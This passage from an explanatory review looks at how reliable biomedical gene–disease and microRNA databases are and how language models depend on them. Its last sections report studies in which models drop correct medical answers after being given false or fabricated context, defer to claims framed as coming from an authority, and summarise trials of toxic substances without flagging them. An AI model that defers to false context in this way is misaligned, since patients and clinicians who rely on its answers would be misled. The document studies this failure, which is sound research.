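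The reputations of the journal and the authors' institution didn't improve the predictions. But Danchev and colleagues had found that claims in prominent journals replicated somewhat more often, so the evidence on journals is mixed.

Better text mining would remove only some of the errors. *GeneReL* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 extractions by a newer system based on a language model, in which about 90% matched the source. An extraction that matches its source can still be false if the source is wrong.

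### Heavily studied genes

Paper counts are even less informative when they include every paper that discusses a gene and a disease together. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, combined gene-activity data from 619 studies and more than 41,000 patients, covering 104 diseases and other conditions. For each condition, they ranked genes by how clearly their activity differed between patients and controls. For gene–disease pairs with at least ten publications, they compared this ranking with the number of publications.

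The correlation was practically zero (−0.003). Only 19.5% of the pairs showed a difference in activity at a false discovery rate of 5%. Publication counts also had practically no correlation with the strength of GWAS signals. They did rise slightly with the number of entries a gene already had in Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions (correlation 0.11). Haynes and colleagues think that researchers choose well-described genes because hypotheses about them are easier to form, which leads to still more entries for the same genes.

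The 19.5% is not an estimate of how many published links are true. BRCA1, for example, is a well-established breast cancer gene because of inherited mutations, and its activity need not differ between patients and controls. A gene's activity can also change as a result of a disease that it doesn't cause. The figure also means little without knowing what share of unstudied genes would pass the same test. The lack of correlation between the number of papers and the strength of the effect is more informative, although the analysis leaves out pairs with fewer than ten papers and so compares popular genes only with very popular ones. Among such pairs, a model that treats the number of papers as a sign of a strong effect will often be wrong.

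Attention also affects which true findings reach a database. *Positive genetic interactions have greater scientific impact* (2025) compared 1.3 million yeast gene interactions from one large screen with the curated literature. The literature under-represented positive interactions, in which losing both genes does less harm than expected.

### Chains of database entries

Some AI systems combine several entries to predict an effect that no paper has reported. Zheng and colleagues tested this approach with experiments in which researchers turned down one gene and measured thousands of others. They used four databases that record whether one gene or protein activates or inhibits another. If A activates B and B inhibits C, turning A down should lower B and therefore raise C.

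The databases linked the two genes in a question by a path of three steps or fewer for only 18% of 16,208 questions about direction. Requiring the last step to regulate gene activity directly reduced this to 16%, and two thirds of those questions had conflicting paths. A majority vote among the paths answered about 10% of all the questions, with an average accuracy of 53.7% across four cell lines, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only questions on which every path agreed lowered accuracy to 48.9%.

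Individual entries could still be mostly right. If each step in a three-step path has an 80% chance of having the right sign, the path's overall sign is right only about 61% of the time, even before accounting for differences between cell types.

Zheng and colleagues also examined SUMMER, a system that gives a language model written descriptions of the genes along with measured results from similar experiments. On questions about direction, it told apart different experiments on the same gene with about 70% accuracy. Removing the descriptions lowered this accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while removing the measured results lowered it to about 51%.

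### Genetic evidence and drug approval

Clinical trials provide another large test. If a database correctly links a gene to a disease, drugs that act on that gene's protein should succeed more often against that disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 81,939 gene–trait links to 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of trials to approval as pairs without it. For evidence from OMIM, a curated database of diseases caused mainly by a single gene, the ratio was 3.7.

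The ratio rose with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, but it didn't depend on the size of the genetic effect. This makes sense because a common variant may change a protein only slightly, while a drug changes it much more. So a replicated GWAS finding shouldn't be discarded just because its effect is small.

These figures come from filtered evidence. Minikel and colleagues accepted GWAS results only if they met the usual strict threshold. They removed most OMIM entries that described only susceptibility to a disease, along with those marked as questionable, and two curators then excluded links they judged unestablished. About 5,700 of the 8,671 OMIM links remained. The results are not evidence for the small candidate-gene studies that such filters are meant to exclude.

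Approval is also an imperfect measure of whether a gene causes a disease, since a drug that targets the right gene can still fail because it is toxic. Curators might be more likely to record a link between a gene and a disease after a drug has worked. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

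Few genes become successful drug targets, even when the evidence for them is good. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of 19 genes with single-gene evidence were targets of approved drugs, compared with 3 of 862 genes with only GWAS evidence.

In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) reproduced the overall result with their own software, then replaced the commercial, curated table of trial outcomes with a much larger one compiled from several public sources.

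| Source of genetic evidence | Approval ratio, curated trial data | Approval ratio, compiled trial data |
|---|---|---|
| ClinVar (disease-causing variants) | 4.39 | 1.18 |
| Open Targets | 2.92 | 1.54 |
| GWAS Catalog | 1.94 | 1.64 |

The compiled data reversed the ranking. The ratio shrank partly because the larger table has a higher overall success rate, which limits how high the ratio can go. But Kostiuk and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the broad, imprecise list of diseases that each drug was supposed to treat. A single curated public source gave about the same result as the commercial one, so the quality of the outcome data mattered more than the choice of genetic database.

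GWAS evidence does less well with curated outcomes partly because a GWAS finds a region of the genome, and someone then has to decide which gene there is responsible. A database can therefore name the wrong gene even when the association has replicated many times. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the gene, using 992 target–disease pairs in which the target was already near a GWAS signal. Picking the nearest gene was associated with 3.8 times the odds of approval. A machine-learning score from Open Targets did about as well, at 3.4 times.

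The third method, which looks for variants that affect both the disease and a gene's activity, did not predict approval (odds ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.53 to 1.53). Of the 34 genes selected this way that weren't the nearest, only one was the target of an approved drug. Drug companies may have favoured nearby genes in the past, which would make the simplest method look better than it is, and Ji and colleagues could only partly correct for that. The earlier *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) found that this kind of evidence had some value (approval ratio 1.57), but much less than evidence from variants likely to damage the protein itself (2.84).

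Requiring several methods to agree is not necessarily safer than relying on one. *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* (2026) found that the best way to rank many genes was usually to keep those with a strong signal from at least one method, because requiring agreement could exclude good targets.

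## What database curators record and what they leave out

Before Minikel and colleagues compared genetic evidence with drug approvals, they removed links that OMIM's curators had marked as questionable. They could do this only because the curators had recorded their doubts. In many databases, the entry for a discredited finding looks just like the entry for a sound one. Whether a user can tell them apart depends on which findings the curators include, which details they keep, and what they do when a later study contradicts a finding.

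### Evidence codes for microRNAs and diseases

HMDD's curators work mostly from abstracts. *HMDD v3.0* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) describes how they searched PubMed for "microRNA", "miRNA" or "miR", read the abstracts, and recorded the microRNA, the disease, the paper's identifier and the evidence for the link. One paper with experimental support is enough for an entry. Version 3.0 had 32,281 entries from 17,412 papers, and version 4.0 has 53,530 entries (Cui, Zhong and colleagues, *HMDD v4.0*).

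Each entry in version 3.0 has one of 20 evidence codes, which fall into six categories.

| Category | Entries | Share | What the codes cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9,064 | 28% | Genes that the microRNA acts on, molecules that act on it, and possible treatments |
| Tissue | 8,230 | 25% | An unusual level in diseased tissue |
| Other | 7,921 | 25% | Anything else |
| Circulation | 4,120 | 13% | Possible blood markers for diagnosis or prognosis |
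| Genetics | 2,302 | 7% | Experiments that raise or lower the microRNA, and GWAS |
| Epigenetics | 644 | 2% | Epigenetic changes, such as chemical marks on DNA |

Huang and colleagues warn that evidence from microRNA levels is often weak or preliminary, and they provide codes for the kind of study so that users can judge the evidence for themselves. With the codes, a user can separate a blood marker from an experiment in cells. But the codes don't record a study's size or quality, so a comparison of 20 patients gets the same code as a comparison of 2,000. None of the 20 codes is for a study that looked for a link and didn't find one.

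Of the 12,350 entries about microRNA levels in tissue or blood, 5,341 (43%) have a "non-specific" code, which doesn't indicate whether the level went up or down. If one study finds a microRNA raised in breast cancer and another finds it lowered, both could have the same code and appear to agree.

Curators can record more detail. According to Luo, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in the development of targeting microRNAs in human disease*, an older database, PhenomiR, included the sample size, the size of the change, and whether the samples came from patients or cell cultures. It covered only 542 studies and was last updated in 2011.

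When curators store only positive findings, the list of diseases linked to a microRNA will almost inevitably grow. In version 2.0 of HMDD, miR-21 was linked to 33% of all the diseases in the database. In version 3.0, which covered more than twice as many diseases, it was linked to 36%. Huang and colleagues conclude that microRNAs with so many links are unlikely to be useful markers. They explain how users can submit new evidence but don't describe a procedure for withdrawing an entry after a failed replication.

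HMDD later added a separate set of causal links. *DisiMiR* (Wang and McGeachie, 2022) explains that a study qualifies only if the researchers increased or reduced the microRNA in cells or animals that model the disease. This is an improvement, because a disease can itself change a microRNA's level. But adding a synthetic microRNA counts, so the experiments in which large doses of miR-34a slowed cancer cells would qualify, even though the natural molecule may not slow them.

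Users would struggle to infer the causal label from ordinary associations. Wang and McGeachie cite a test of 36 programs that predict links between microRNAs and diseases. The best scored 0.538 at separating causal microRNAs from the rest, when random guessing would score 0.5.

### Suspect entries in HMDD

In *Prediction of miRNA-disease Associations using an Evolutionary Tuned Latent Semantic Analysis*, Pallez, Gardès and Pasquier (2017) used the prediction program MiRAI to look for wrong entries in an earlier version of HMDD. MiRAI places microRNAs and diseases in a mathematical space, using each microRNA's known diseases, target genes, family and neighbours in the genome. An entry is suspect if it links a microRNA to a disease far from it in this space. The program flagged 86 entries, and the team read the papers they were based on.

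More than half of the flagged entries (57%) came from studies of how treatments affect cancer cells or how microRNA levels change as a cancer progresses, but the team wanted only comparisons between healthy and sick people. Another 19% came from studies of microRNAs in blood, which the team left out because researchers dispute their value. Most of the others had more basic faults. Some came from studies that used control cells from a sick patient, some came from tables extracted automatically without checking the statistics, and some were only computer predictions. The team found no explanation for eight entries and couldn't check another because the paper was in Chinese.

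These results can't provide an error rate for HMDD, because the team checked only the entries that MiRAI rated least likely. The 86 could include true but unusual links, and the check would miss false links that resemble other false links. The team's standard was also stricter than HMDD's, which doesn't require a comparison with healthy people. Fewer than 20 of the 86 seem to be errors by any standard.

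After the team removed the entries it had judged invalid, MiRAI's average score on 15 well-studied diseases rose from 0.880 to 0.889. The increase is weak evidence that the entries were false, since deleting the data a program predicts worst usually improves its score.

### "Strong" and "weak" microRNA targets

miRTarBase, which records the genes that microRNAs act on, grades its entries by laboratory method. *Computational Methods and Software Tools for Functional Analysis of miRNA Data* lists three methods that count as strong evidence: reporter assays, Western blots (which measure a protein) and quantitative PCR (which measures messenger RNA). Methods that examine thousands of genes at once count as weak. The most common of these is CLIP-seq, in which researchers fix a protein such as Argonaute to the RNA it is touching and then sequence that RNA.

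Figures in *miRTarBase 2016* and *miRTarBase 2025* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) show that the database has grown mainly by adding weak evidence.

| Version | MicroRNA–target pairs | Pairs with a reporter assay or Western blot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (2015) | 366,181 | 7,439 | 2.0% |
| 9.0 (2021) | 2,200,449 | 18,751 | 0.9% |
| 10.0 (2024) | 3,817,550 | 27,595 | 0.7% |

At most another 19,308 pairs are supported only by quantitative PCR, so nearly 99% of the pairs in a database of "experimentally validated" targets lack strong evidence by the database's own definition. Cui and colleagues say that CLIP-seq provides weaker evidence and that users can choose entries by confidence level, but a system that retrieves the pairs without their confidence levels can't do this.

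The grades are informative. *Inferring microRNA regulation* trained a target-prediction program on miRTarBase and found that leaving out pairs supported by a single weak experiment improved its performance in every organism tested. But "strong" means only that someone tested the pair with a more direct method, not that another laboratory repeated the result. Reporter assays also tend to use large doses of synthetic microRNA. CLIP-seq can detect binding at natural levels, though it can't show whether the binding reduces the gene's output. Some of the weak evidence may therefore be more relevant than the strong to what a microRNA does in an ordinary cell.

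Unlike HMDD, miRTarBase has a label for pairs that researchers tested without finding an effect. Curators seldom use it. Kern and colleagues found that about 97% of the entries are positive.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs to help curators by highlighting sentences about microRNA targets. People then check everything before it enters the database. The model recognised 91% of 12,615 sentences that curators had already accepted and missed the other 9%. Because the test included only valid sentences, it didn't measure how often the model would highlight a sentence that reports no effect.

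### Gene–disease links and the DisGeNET score

CTD's curators also read papers, and they label each gene–disease link "therapeutic," "marker/mechanism," or both. "Therapeutic" is for genes that are or may be targets for treatment. "Marker/mechanism" covers both genes that help cause a disease and genes that merely vary with it. Neither label reflects the size of the study or whether anyone has replicated it, and CTD has no label for a link that failed to replicate.

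CTD also has a much larger set of inferred links. If a chemical affects a gene and also has a link to a disease, the software infers a link between the gene and the disease, even if no paper has studied the two together. Users can exclude these inferred links, as Galhardo, Berninger and colleagues (2015) did in *Cell type-selective disease-association of genes under high regulatory load* to make their list of liver disease genes more reliable.

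DisGeNET combines CTD's curated links with those from other databases and from text mining, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Version 7, released in 2020, used the formula

score = C + M + I + L.

C is 0.3 if one curated database lists the link, 0.5 if two do and 0.6 if three or more do. M is 0.2 if there is evidence from rats or mice. I is 0.1 if the link can be inferred from certain databases of variants or symptoms, including the GWAS Catalog. L is 0.01 for each paper found by text mining, up to 0.1.

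The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Association | C | M | I | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene X and depression: one curated database, five papers | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A replicated GWAS finding: no curated database, 20 papers | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| A single-gene disease: three curated databases, a mouse model, known variants, 50 papers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

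The third case probably deserves its high score. But gene X, whose association failed to replicate in two large studies, scores higher than a GWAS finding that did replicate. GWAS evidence may deserve a low weight because it can point to the wrong gene. Still, the formula has no term for sample size, effect size or replication.

The score also can't fall when a replication fails. If the text-mining software counts the abstracts of the two failed replications, gene X's score rises from 0.35 to 0.37. If two more curated databases add gene X because of the same 2003 paper, C doubles to 0.6 without any new data.

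DisGeNET has a separate measure of disagreement, the evidence index, which is the share of papers on a gene-disease link that support it. This helps, but the index counts every paper equally. If ten small studies support a link and two very large ones don't, the index is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, even though the two large studies are far more informative than the ten small ones combined.

Researchers often apply a cutoff to the score. Lodovichi, Mercatanti and colleagues (2019), in *Computational analysis of data from a genome-wide screening identifies new PARP1 functional interactors*, kept only links that scored above 0.2 when they looked for cancer genes. Under the version 7 formula, a link supported by a mouse study and one abstract would score 0.21 and pass, while the replicated GWAS finding in the table would fall just short.

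A cutoff may also remove less than users expect. Galhardo and colleagues used version 2.1, in which the weights were different and a score of 0.2 marked the curated links. Of 19,238 protein-coding genes, 5,853 (30%) still had a link to at least one disease, compared with 18% in OMIM. When so many genes count as disease genes, finding some on a list of candidates is not surprising.

The same entries can seem to confirm a new result when they only repeat earlier work. Yu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Transcriptomic and Single-Cell Analysis*, found a set of inflammation genes that were more active in both fatty liver disease and rheumatoid arthritis. In DisGeNET, these genes had their strongest links to the same two diseases. The team rightly warns that this match is background information and can't count as independent validation.

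### A label for "no association"

PsyGeNET, a database of genes and psychiatric disorders, is unusual because its curators record negative findings, as SzGene's did for schizophrenia until 2011. Gutiérrez-Sacristán, Bravo and colleagues (2017), in *Text mining and expert curation to develop a database on psychiatric diseases*, first used a program called BeFree to search a million abstracts for sentences that connect a gene to a disorder. Pairs of experts then read the abstracts, and the full papers where necessary, and labeled each one.

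Experts marked a paper "Association" if it clearly reported a link between the gene and the disorder, "No Association" if it clearly reported that there was none, and "False" if it mentioned both but didn't test the link. They could also mark a paper "Not Clear". "Error" was for mistakes by the software. In one case, BeFree mistook OCT, a type of eye scan, for a gene and "foveal depression", a dip in the retina, for the mood disorder.

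The two experts agreed on 69% of the papers, and a third expert reviewed the rest. A finding entered the database only if at least two experts gave it the same label and that label was "Association" or "No Association". Of the 3,701 judgements on which two experts agreed, 1,226 (33%) were "False" or "Error", meaning that what the software found was no evidence for or against a link. Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues point out that nobody had checked DisGeNET's text-mined links in this way.

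The new version of PsyGeNET had 1,606 gene–disorder pairs, and 489 of them (30%) had at least one paper that reported no association. A database without a label for negative findings would omit them or, worse, count them as support for an association.

The 30% isn't an estimate for psychiatric genetics as a whole. To keep the work manageable, the team left out pairs already in other curated databases, papers published before 2000, and papers in journals with a low impact factor. It also considered only the five most recent papers on each pair. About 71% of the pairs the experts reviewed had just one paper, so most had no replication attempt to record.

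The label also treats all studies alike, so a null result from 200 people and one from 200,000 are both "No Association". Judging a study's quality is harder than reading its conclusion, and even these experts reported difficulty assessing the statistics in some papers, including GWAS.

Checking the papers took substantial work but was feasible. The team's 22 curators, most of them volunteers from an addiction research network who received authorship in return, finished the first round of 2,909 papers in 33 days. Doing the same for every disease would take far more people, who would have to keep revisiting old entries as new studies appeared.

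### Expert panels and the Brugada genes

ClinGen, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, grades the whole body of evidence for a gene–disease link. It works mainly on rare diseases that a single gene can cause. Curators award up to 12 points for genetic evidence, such as harmful variants in unrelated patients, and up to 6 for laboratory evidence, such as an animal with the same defect.

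| Points | Grade |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 | Limited |
| 7 to 11 | Moderate |
| 12 to 18 | Strong |
| 12 to 18, with replication over time | Definitive |

A link therefore cannot get the top grade without replication, however many points it has. A panel of experts on the disease then reviews the result. If there is serious evidence against the link, the panel can mark it "disputed" or "refuted" regardless of its points.

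In 2018, a ClinGen panel reappraised 21 genes that laboratories were testing in patients with suspected Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Curators first graded the evidence for one gene, SCN5A, as definitive and for the other 20 as limited. The panel then reviewed those 20 and reclassified them all as disputed. Sequencing of the general population had shown that many of the variants blamed for the syndrome were too common to cause such a rare disease.

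A patient with a variant in one of the 20 genes might have received a false explanation for a dangerous condition, and relatives without it might have received false reassurance. If the panel is right, a model that retrieved the old claims would be wrong about 20 of the 21 genes. It would do better on questions about patients, because the remaining gene, SCN5A, accounts for most of the genetic diagnoses. "Disputed" is also weaker than "refuted", so better evidence could still link a few of the 20 genes to the condition.

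The points alone would not have exposed the problem, because they mostly add up the evidence for a link, and all 20 genes had some. Someone had to look for evidence against the links and weigh it, and the database needed a label for the result.

ClinGen's main limitation is coverage. It has graded a few thousand gene–disease pairs, while version 7 of DisGeNET had more than 1.1 million. Its method also doesn't suit common variants with small effects, so its panels would probably not assess a claim like the one about gene X and depression. A missing ClinGen grade is therefore not evidence that a link is false.

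### Reasons to keep weak entries

Nearly every sound finding begins with a small amount of evidence, so curators who wait for replication will leave it out of a database for years. For a rare disease, the only evidence may be one family with an unusual variant. A doctor who sees a second such family needs to be able to find the record of the first. ClinGen's "limited" grade keeps such a claim visible without presenting it as established.

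Deleting a discredited entry can also backfire. If curators remove gene X, a text-mining program may find the 2003 paper again and put it back. If they instead mark the entry "disputed" and attach the two large studies, users can see that the finding was challenged and why, which they couldn't learn from an empty result.

The case for using weak entries to make discoveries is harder to assess. After Pallez and colleagues cleaned their copy of HMDD, MiRAI predicted 126 new links between microRNAs and diseases. The team found that recent papers had already reported 54 of them. Wang and McGeachie checked microRNAs that their program classified as causal but HMDD did not. Of those that papers had discussed, 78.4% had published support for a causal role.

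Both teams checked their predictions against a literature that rarely reports negative results. If almost any microRNA tested in a cancer ends up in a positive paper, a program could score well by predicting which microRNAs researchers will study next. Neither team reported how many randomly chosen pairs would have passed the same check.

A better approach is to keep weak entries but grade them, so that users can decide which to include. OpenGenes, a database of genes related to ageing, grades its entries from 1 (most confident) to 5. *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging* (Gross, Ehlert and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might slow ageing. Only 26 of the 2,358 genes had the top grade, which requires evidence that changing the gene's activity extends a mammal's life.

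The team used genes of all grades to explore which drugs act near which ageing processes. It used only grades 1 and 2 to validate its measure of whether a drug would help or harm, because genes graded 3 to 5 added substantial noise to that measure. The method then identified all eight of the life-extending drugs that the team could fully assess in mice, along with three of seven that had failed to extend life. With so few drugs, neither rate is precise. A plain list of the 2,358 genes, without grades, would not have let the team use the database in both ways.

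How reliable an answer needs to be depends on whether the person who receives it can test it. A researcher who gets ten leads from a database and tests them all may be happy if one is real, but a patient who asks whether a variant explains a heart condition usually can't test the answer.

### How retractions reach a database

Retraction is the clearest reason to withdraw an entry, and software can do much of the checking. Retraction Watch keeps a list of retracted papers. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scientific papers, acquired the list in 2023 and made it free to use. A database that stores an identifier for each entry's source can compare its sources with the list and flag any matches.

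chem-bla-ics' *Retracted articles in Wikidata* (2025) describes this process for Wikidata, a general database that anyone can edit. The blog's author regularly runs a script that copies retraction notices from Crossref. By February 2025, Wikidata listed about 21,000 retracted articles, and 499 of its statements cited one as support. The author, who also works on WikiPathways, a database of processes in cells, thinks a database shouldn't contain knowledge that rests only on a retracted article. Before the list became free, he and a colleague had wanted access to it but couldn't afford it.

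The count of 499 is small for a database of Wikidata's size, and some of the statements may be true or have other sources. It is also weak evidence about biomedical databases, which rely more heavily on individual papers. The papers with wrong gene sequences, some of which had reached gene databases, are a more direct test. Journals had retracted only 11 of the 712 that Park and colleagues identified, so a perfect check for retractions would have caught fewer than 2% of them.

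Checking for retractions would help even less with candidate genes. Journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, not because an honest study of 400 people happened to produce a false positive. The paper on gene X would not be retracted even after two large studies had contradicted it, so curators need a separate way to record failed replications.

Corrections must also reach every copy. HMDD stores each paper's PubMed identifier, so its curators could find and remove entries from retracted papers. But miRTarBase imports disease links from HMDD, and HMDD's website displays targets from miRTarBase and disease genes from DisGeNET. If one team withdraws an entry, the others will still show it until they update their copies.

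### What happens to labels in a merged graph

PrimeKG imported the DisGeNET file without its columns for the score, the evidence index, the number of papers, and the years of the first and latest reports. If the three associations in the earlier table had all been in that file, their scores of 0.35, 0.20 and 1.00 would have been lost, and the three links would look equally well supported.

PrimeKG uses DisGeNET's curated file, which excludes associations that come only from text mining. This removes many errors like the OCT one. But the file also excludes associations that come only from the GWAS Catalog, because DisGeNET classes those as inferred. A candidate-gene claim that a CTD curator took from one small paper could therefore enter PrimeKG through this file, while a replicated GWAS finding without a curated source could not.

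OptimusKG keeps the DisGeNET columns and also handles some disagreements between sources. Vittor and colleagues allow only one link between any two entities. If sources give different types of relation, the software uses the type that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority, stores what each source reported, and flags combinations that may conflict. The flag would not detect a failed replication, because finding no link between gene X and depression is not a different type of relation. Links between diseases and symptoms have a field for recording that a symptom is absent, but no similar field is listed for links between diseases and genes.

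Keeping the labels is only useful if users know what they mean. The *Review of databases for experimentally validated human microRNA–mRNA interactions* notes that databases of microRNA targets have no standard way of cataloguing them, and the lack of a standard extends beyond microRNA databases. "Strong" evidence can be a single reporter assay in miRTarBase, but it means at least 12 points and a review by experts in ClinGen, and five or six supporting papers in the literature check that Vittor and colleagues ran on OptimusKG.

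Numerical scores can be even more misleading, because sources may use opposite scales. In that literature check, 5 is the best score and 1 means no support, while in OpenGenes 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. A graph that merged the two without converting them would rank the 26 best-supported ageing genes below all the others.

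## Controlled experiments on models with and without grounding

A false link in a database affects a model's answer only if the model relies on it. Researchers can measure that reliance by asking the model the same questions with and without the database. The database should change little when the model can answer correctly without it, but otherwise the model will probably repeat whatever the database contains.

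### PrimeKG and an invented graph

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested both cases with four OpenAI models. For the first case, they used PrimeKG and 150 to 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Each model answered under three conditions. In the baseline, it had no access to the PrimeKG knowledge graph. In the second, software found the PrimeKG entities closest in meaning to the question and added their direct links to the model's input. In the third, an agent identified the entities, wrote a Cypher query, and retried up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote all the queries, so a weak model's score couldn't suffer from its own bad queries.

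| Model | No graph | Direct links | Agent's query results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The graph never changed accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error was 4 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a small gain or loss. In a pilot with only eight questions, the weakest model answered two more correctly with the graph (a gain of 25 points), and the strongest answered one fewer (a loss of 12.5 points).

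The agent's queries returned something for 82% of the questions, so empty results can't explain much of the failure. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru think the models had already learned PrimeKG's facts in training. Perhaps a list of links is also seldom enough to answer an exam question about a particular patient. A licensing exam tests established medicine, and few of its questions would draw on a disputed gene association, so the result is weak evidence about how much harm PrimeKG's bad entries do.

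For the second case, the researchers built a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote 150 four-option questions about it. Without the graph, the models scored between 21.3% and 23.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the same agent and the fictional graph, they scored between 98.7% and 100%.

A further test put 24 textbook treatments and 80 fictional facts into one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph. On the fictional facts, they scored 22.5% to 32.5% without it and 100% with it. A simple lookup program with no language model also scored 100% on both kinds of question, so the questions were much easier than most clinical ones.

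Both researchers work at Samyama, which makes the graph software they tested, so they have a reason to want graphs to look useful. The PrimeKG result goes against that interest, but their advice to use graphs for private and recent data suits the company, and they haven't yet tested that advice on a real hospital's records.

The fictional graph is the more worrying half of the experiment for medical AI that relies on unreliable databases. The models' deference rate was close to 100%, although none of the entries described anything real. A model would probably also repeat an obscure false record, such as a link between a little-studied microRNA and a rare disease, because nothing in its training would contradict it.

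However, the fictional entries didn't contradict anything the models had learned in training. A model trained on reports of failed replications for a famous candidate gene has evidence against that gene's database entry, so predicting its answer requires a different experiment.

### When the record contradicts the model's memory

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, ran an early version of that experiment on six models that are now outdated. They collected 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses, and altered the answer in each source document by set amounts. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer in 61% of cases, and the Claude Opus of the time in 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both switched in about 90% of cases. Both models therefore deferred less to false documents than to true ones,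 though GPT-4o still gave up most of its correct answers when the document was wrong.

Models were more likely to adopt a document's wrong answer when the error was small and when they were less confident in their own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg.

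A false gene association is more like the 45 mg dose, because an odds ratio of 1.35 is plausible and a model trained on a hundred conflicting papers about a gene may have little confidence in any answer about it.

Newer models can still be misled by false information. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions, with and without a single false sentence in favour of one wrong option. Adding the sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models switched to a wrong answer on 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort, even though Gemini had been slightly more accurate without the sentence.

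These rates aren't estimates of how often a real database would mislead a model, because another AI system wrote the sentences to be plausible and to support a specific wrong answer. Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable, since clinicians and clinical researchers who reviewed a sample of the questions judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of cases.

The models did much better when they were given a true sentence for the right option alongside false sentences for all the others. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, and the stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers. This suggests that a model can often sort out conflicting claims when they appear together, but a database that stores only positive findings would usually supply only one side.

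False claims can persuade models without supporting detail. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare fabricated clinical evidence with a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
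| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

A bare assertion that the wrong option was correct raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing it by 71 points when attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, and by 4 points when attributed to a patient. A database triple is also a bare claim, although it is less direct than telling the model which option to pick.

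*ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar pattern with wrong diagnoses. GPT-5-mini replaced 11.2% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones when advice was attributed to a clinician, compared with 1.4% when the same advice was attributed to a layperson. The difference in accuracy between the two framings was larger for four models with medical training (20.2 to 37.7 points) than for three general ones (4.5 to 14.5 points). If models treat a curated database as an authority, as seems likely, they will defer most to its records.

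Models may accept evidence even when it is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance. It then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the treatments. The models mostly drew the conclusion that the original trial supported. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of the responses did not indicate that anything was wrong.

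The models were asked what the supplied studies showed, so reporting the results accurately isn't quite the same as believing them. But the user of a grounded system sees the answer and often not the studies. A system that can report a trial of a SIM card without comment is unlikely to flag a candidate-gene study of 400 people, which contains nothing absurd.

### Experts trace what retrieval contributes

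Retrieval can also make answers worse by finding the wrong text, even when every source is accurate. To find where this goes wrong, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, half from patients and half in exam style, with and without 16 retrieved passages. The researchers listed 1,924 facts that good answers would need to include. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about whether the passages contained those facts, whether the models cited the useful passages, and whether the answers were accurate and complete.

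Only 21.8% of the passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Fewer than half of the passages the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it was given, and Llama cited about a quarter.

With retrieval, the experts rated 62.0% of GPT-4o's responses as factual, down from 68.0% without it. Some of that difference, 12 responses in 200, could be due to chance. Llama's share fell by one percentage point. In one case, a search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

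Retrieval also led the models to omit facts they had included without it. When the retrieved passages lacked a needed fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no passages. For GPT-4o, the drop was smaller, from 58.1% to 56.4%. Similarly, a model might mention a failed replication when answering from memory but omit it when given a record that doesn't mention it.

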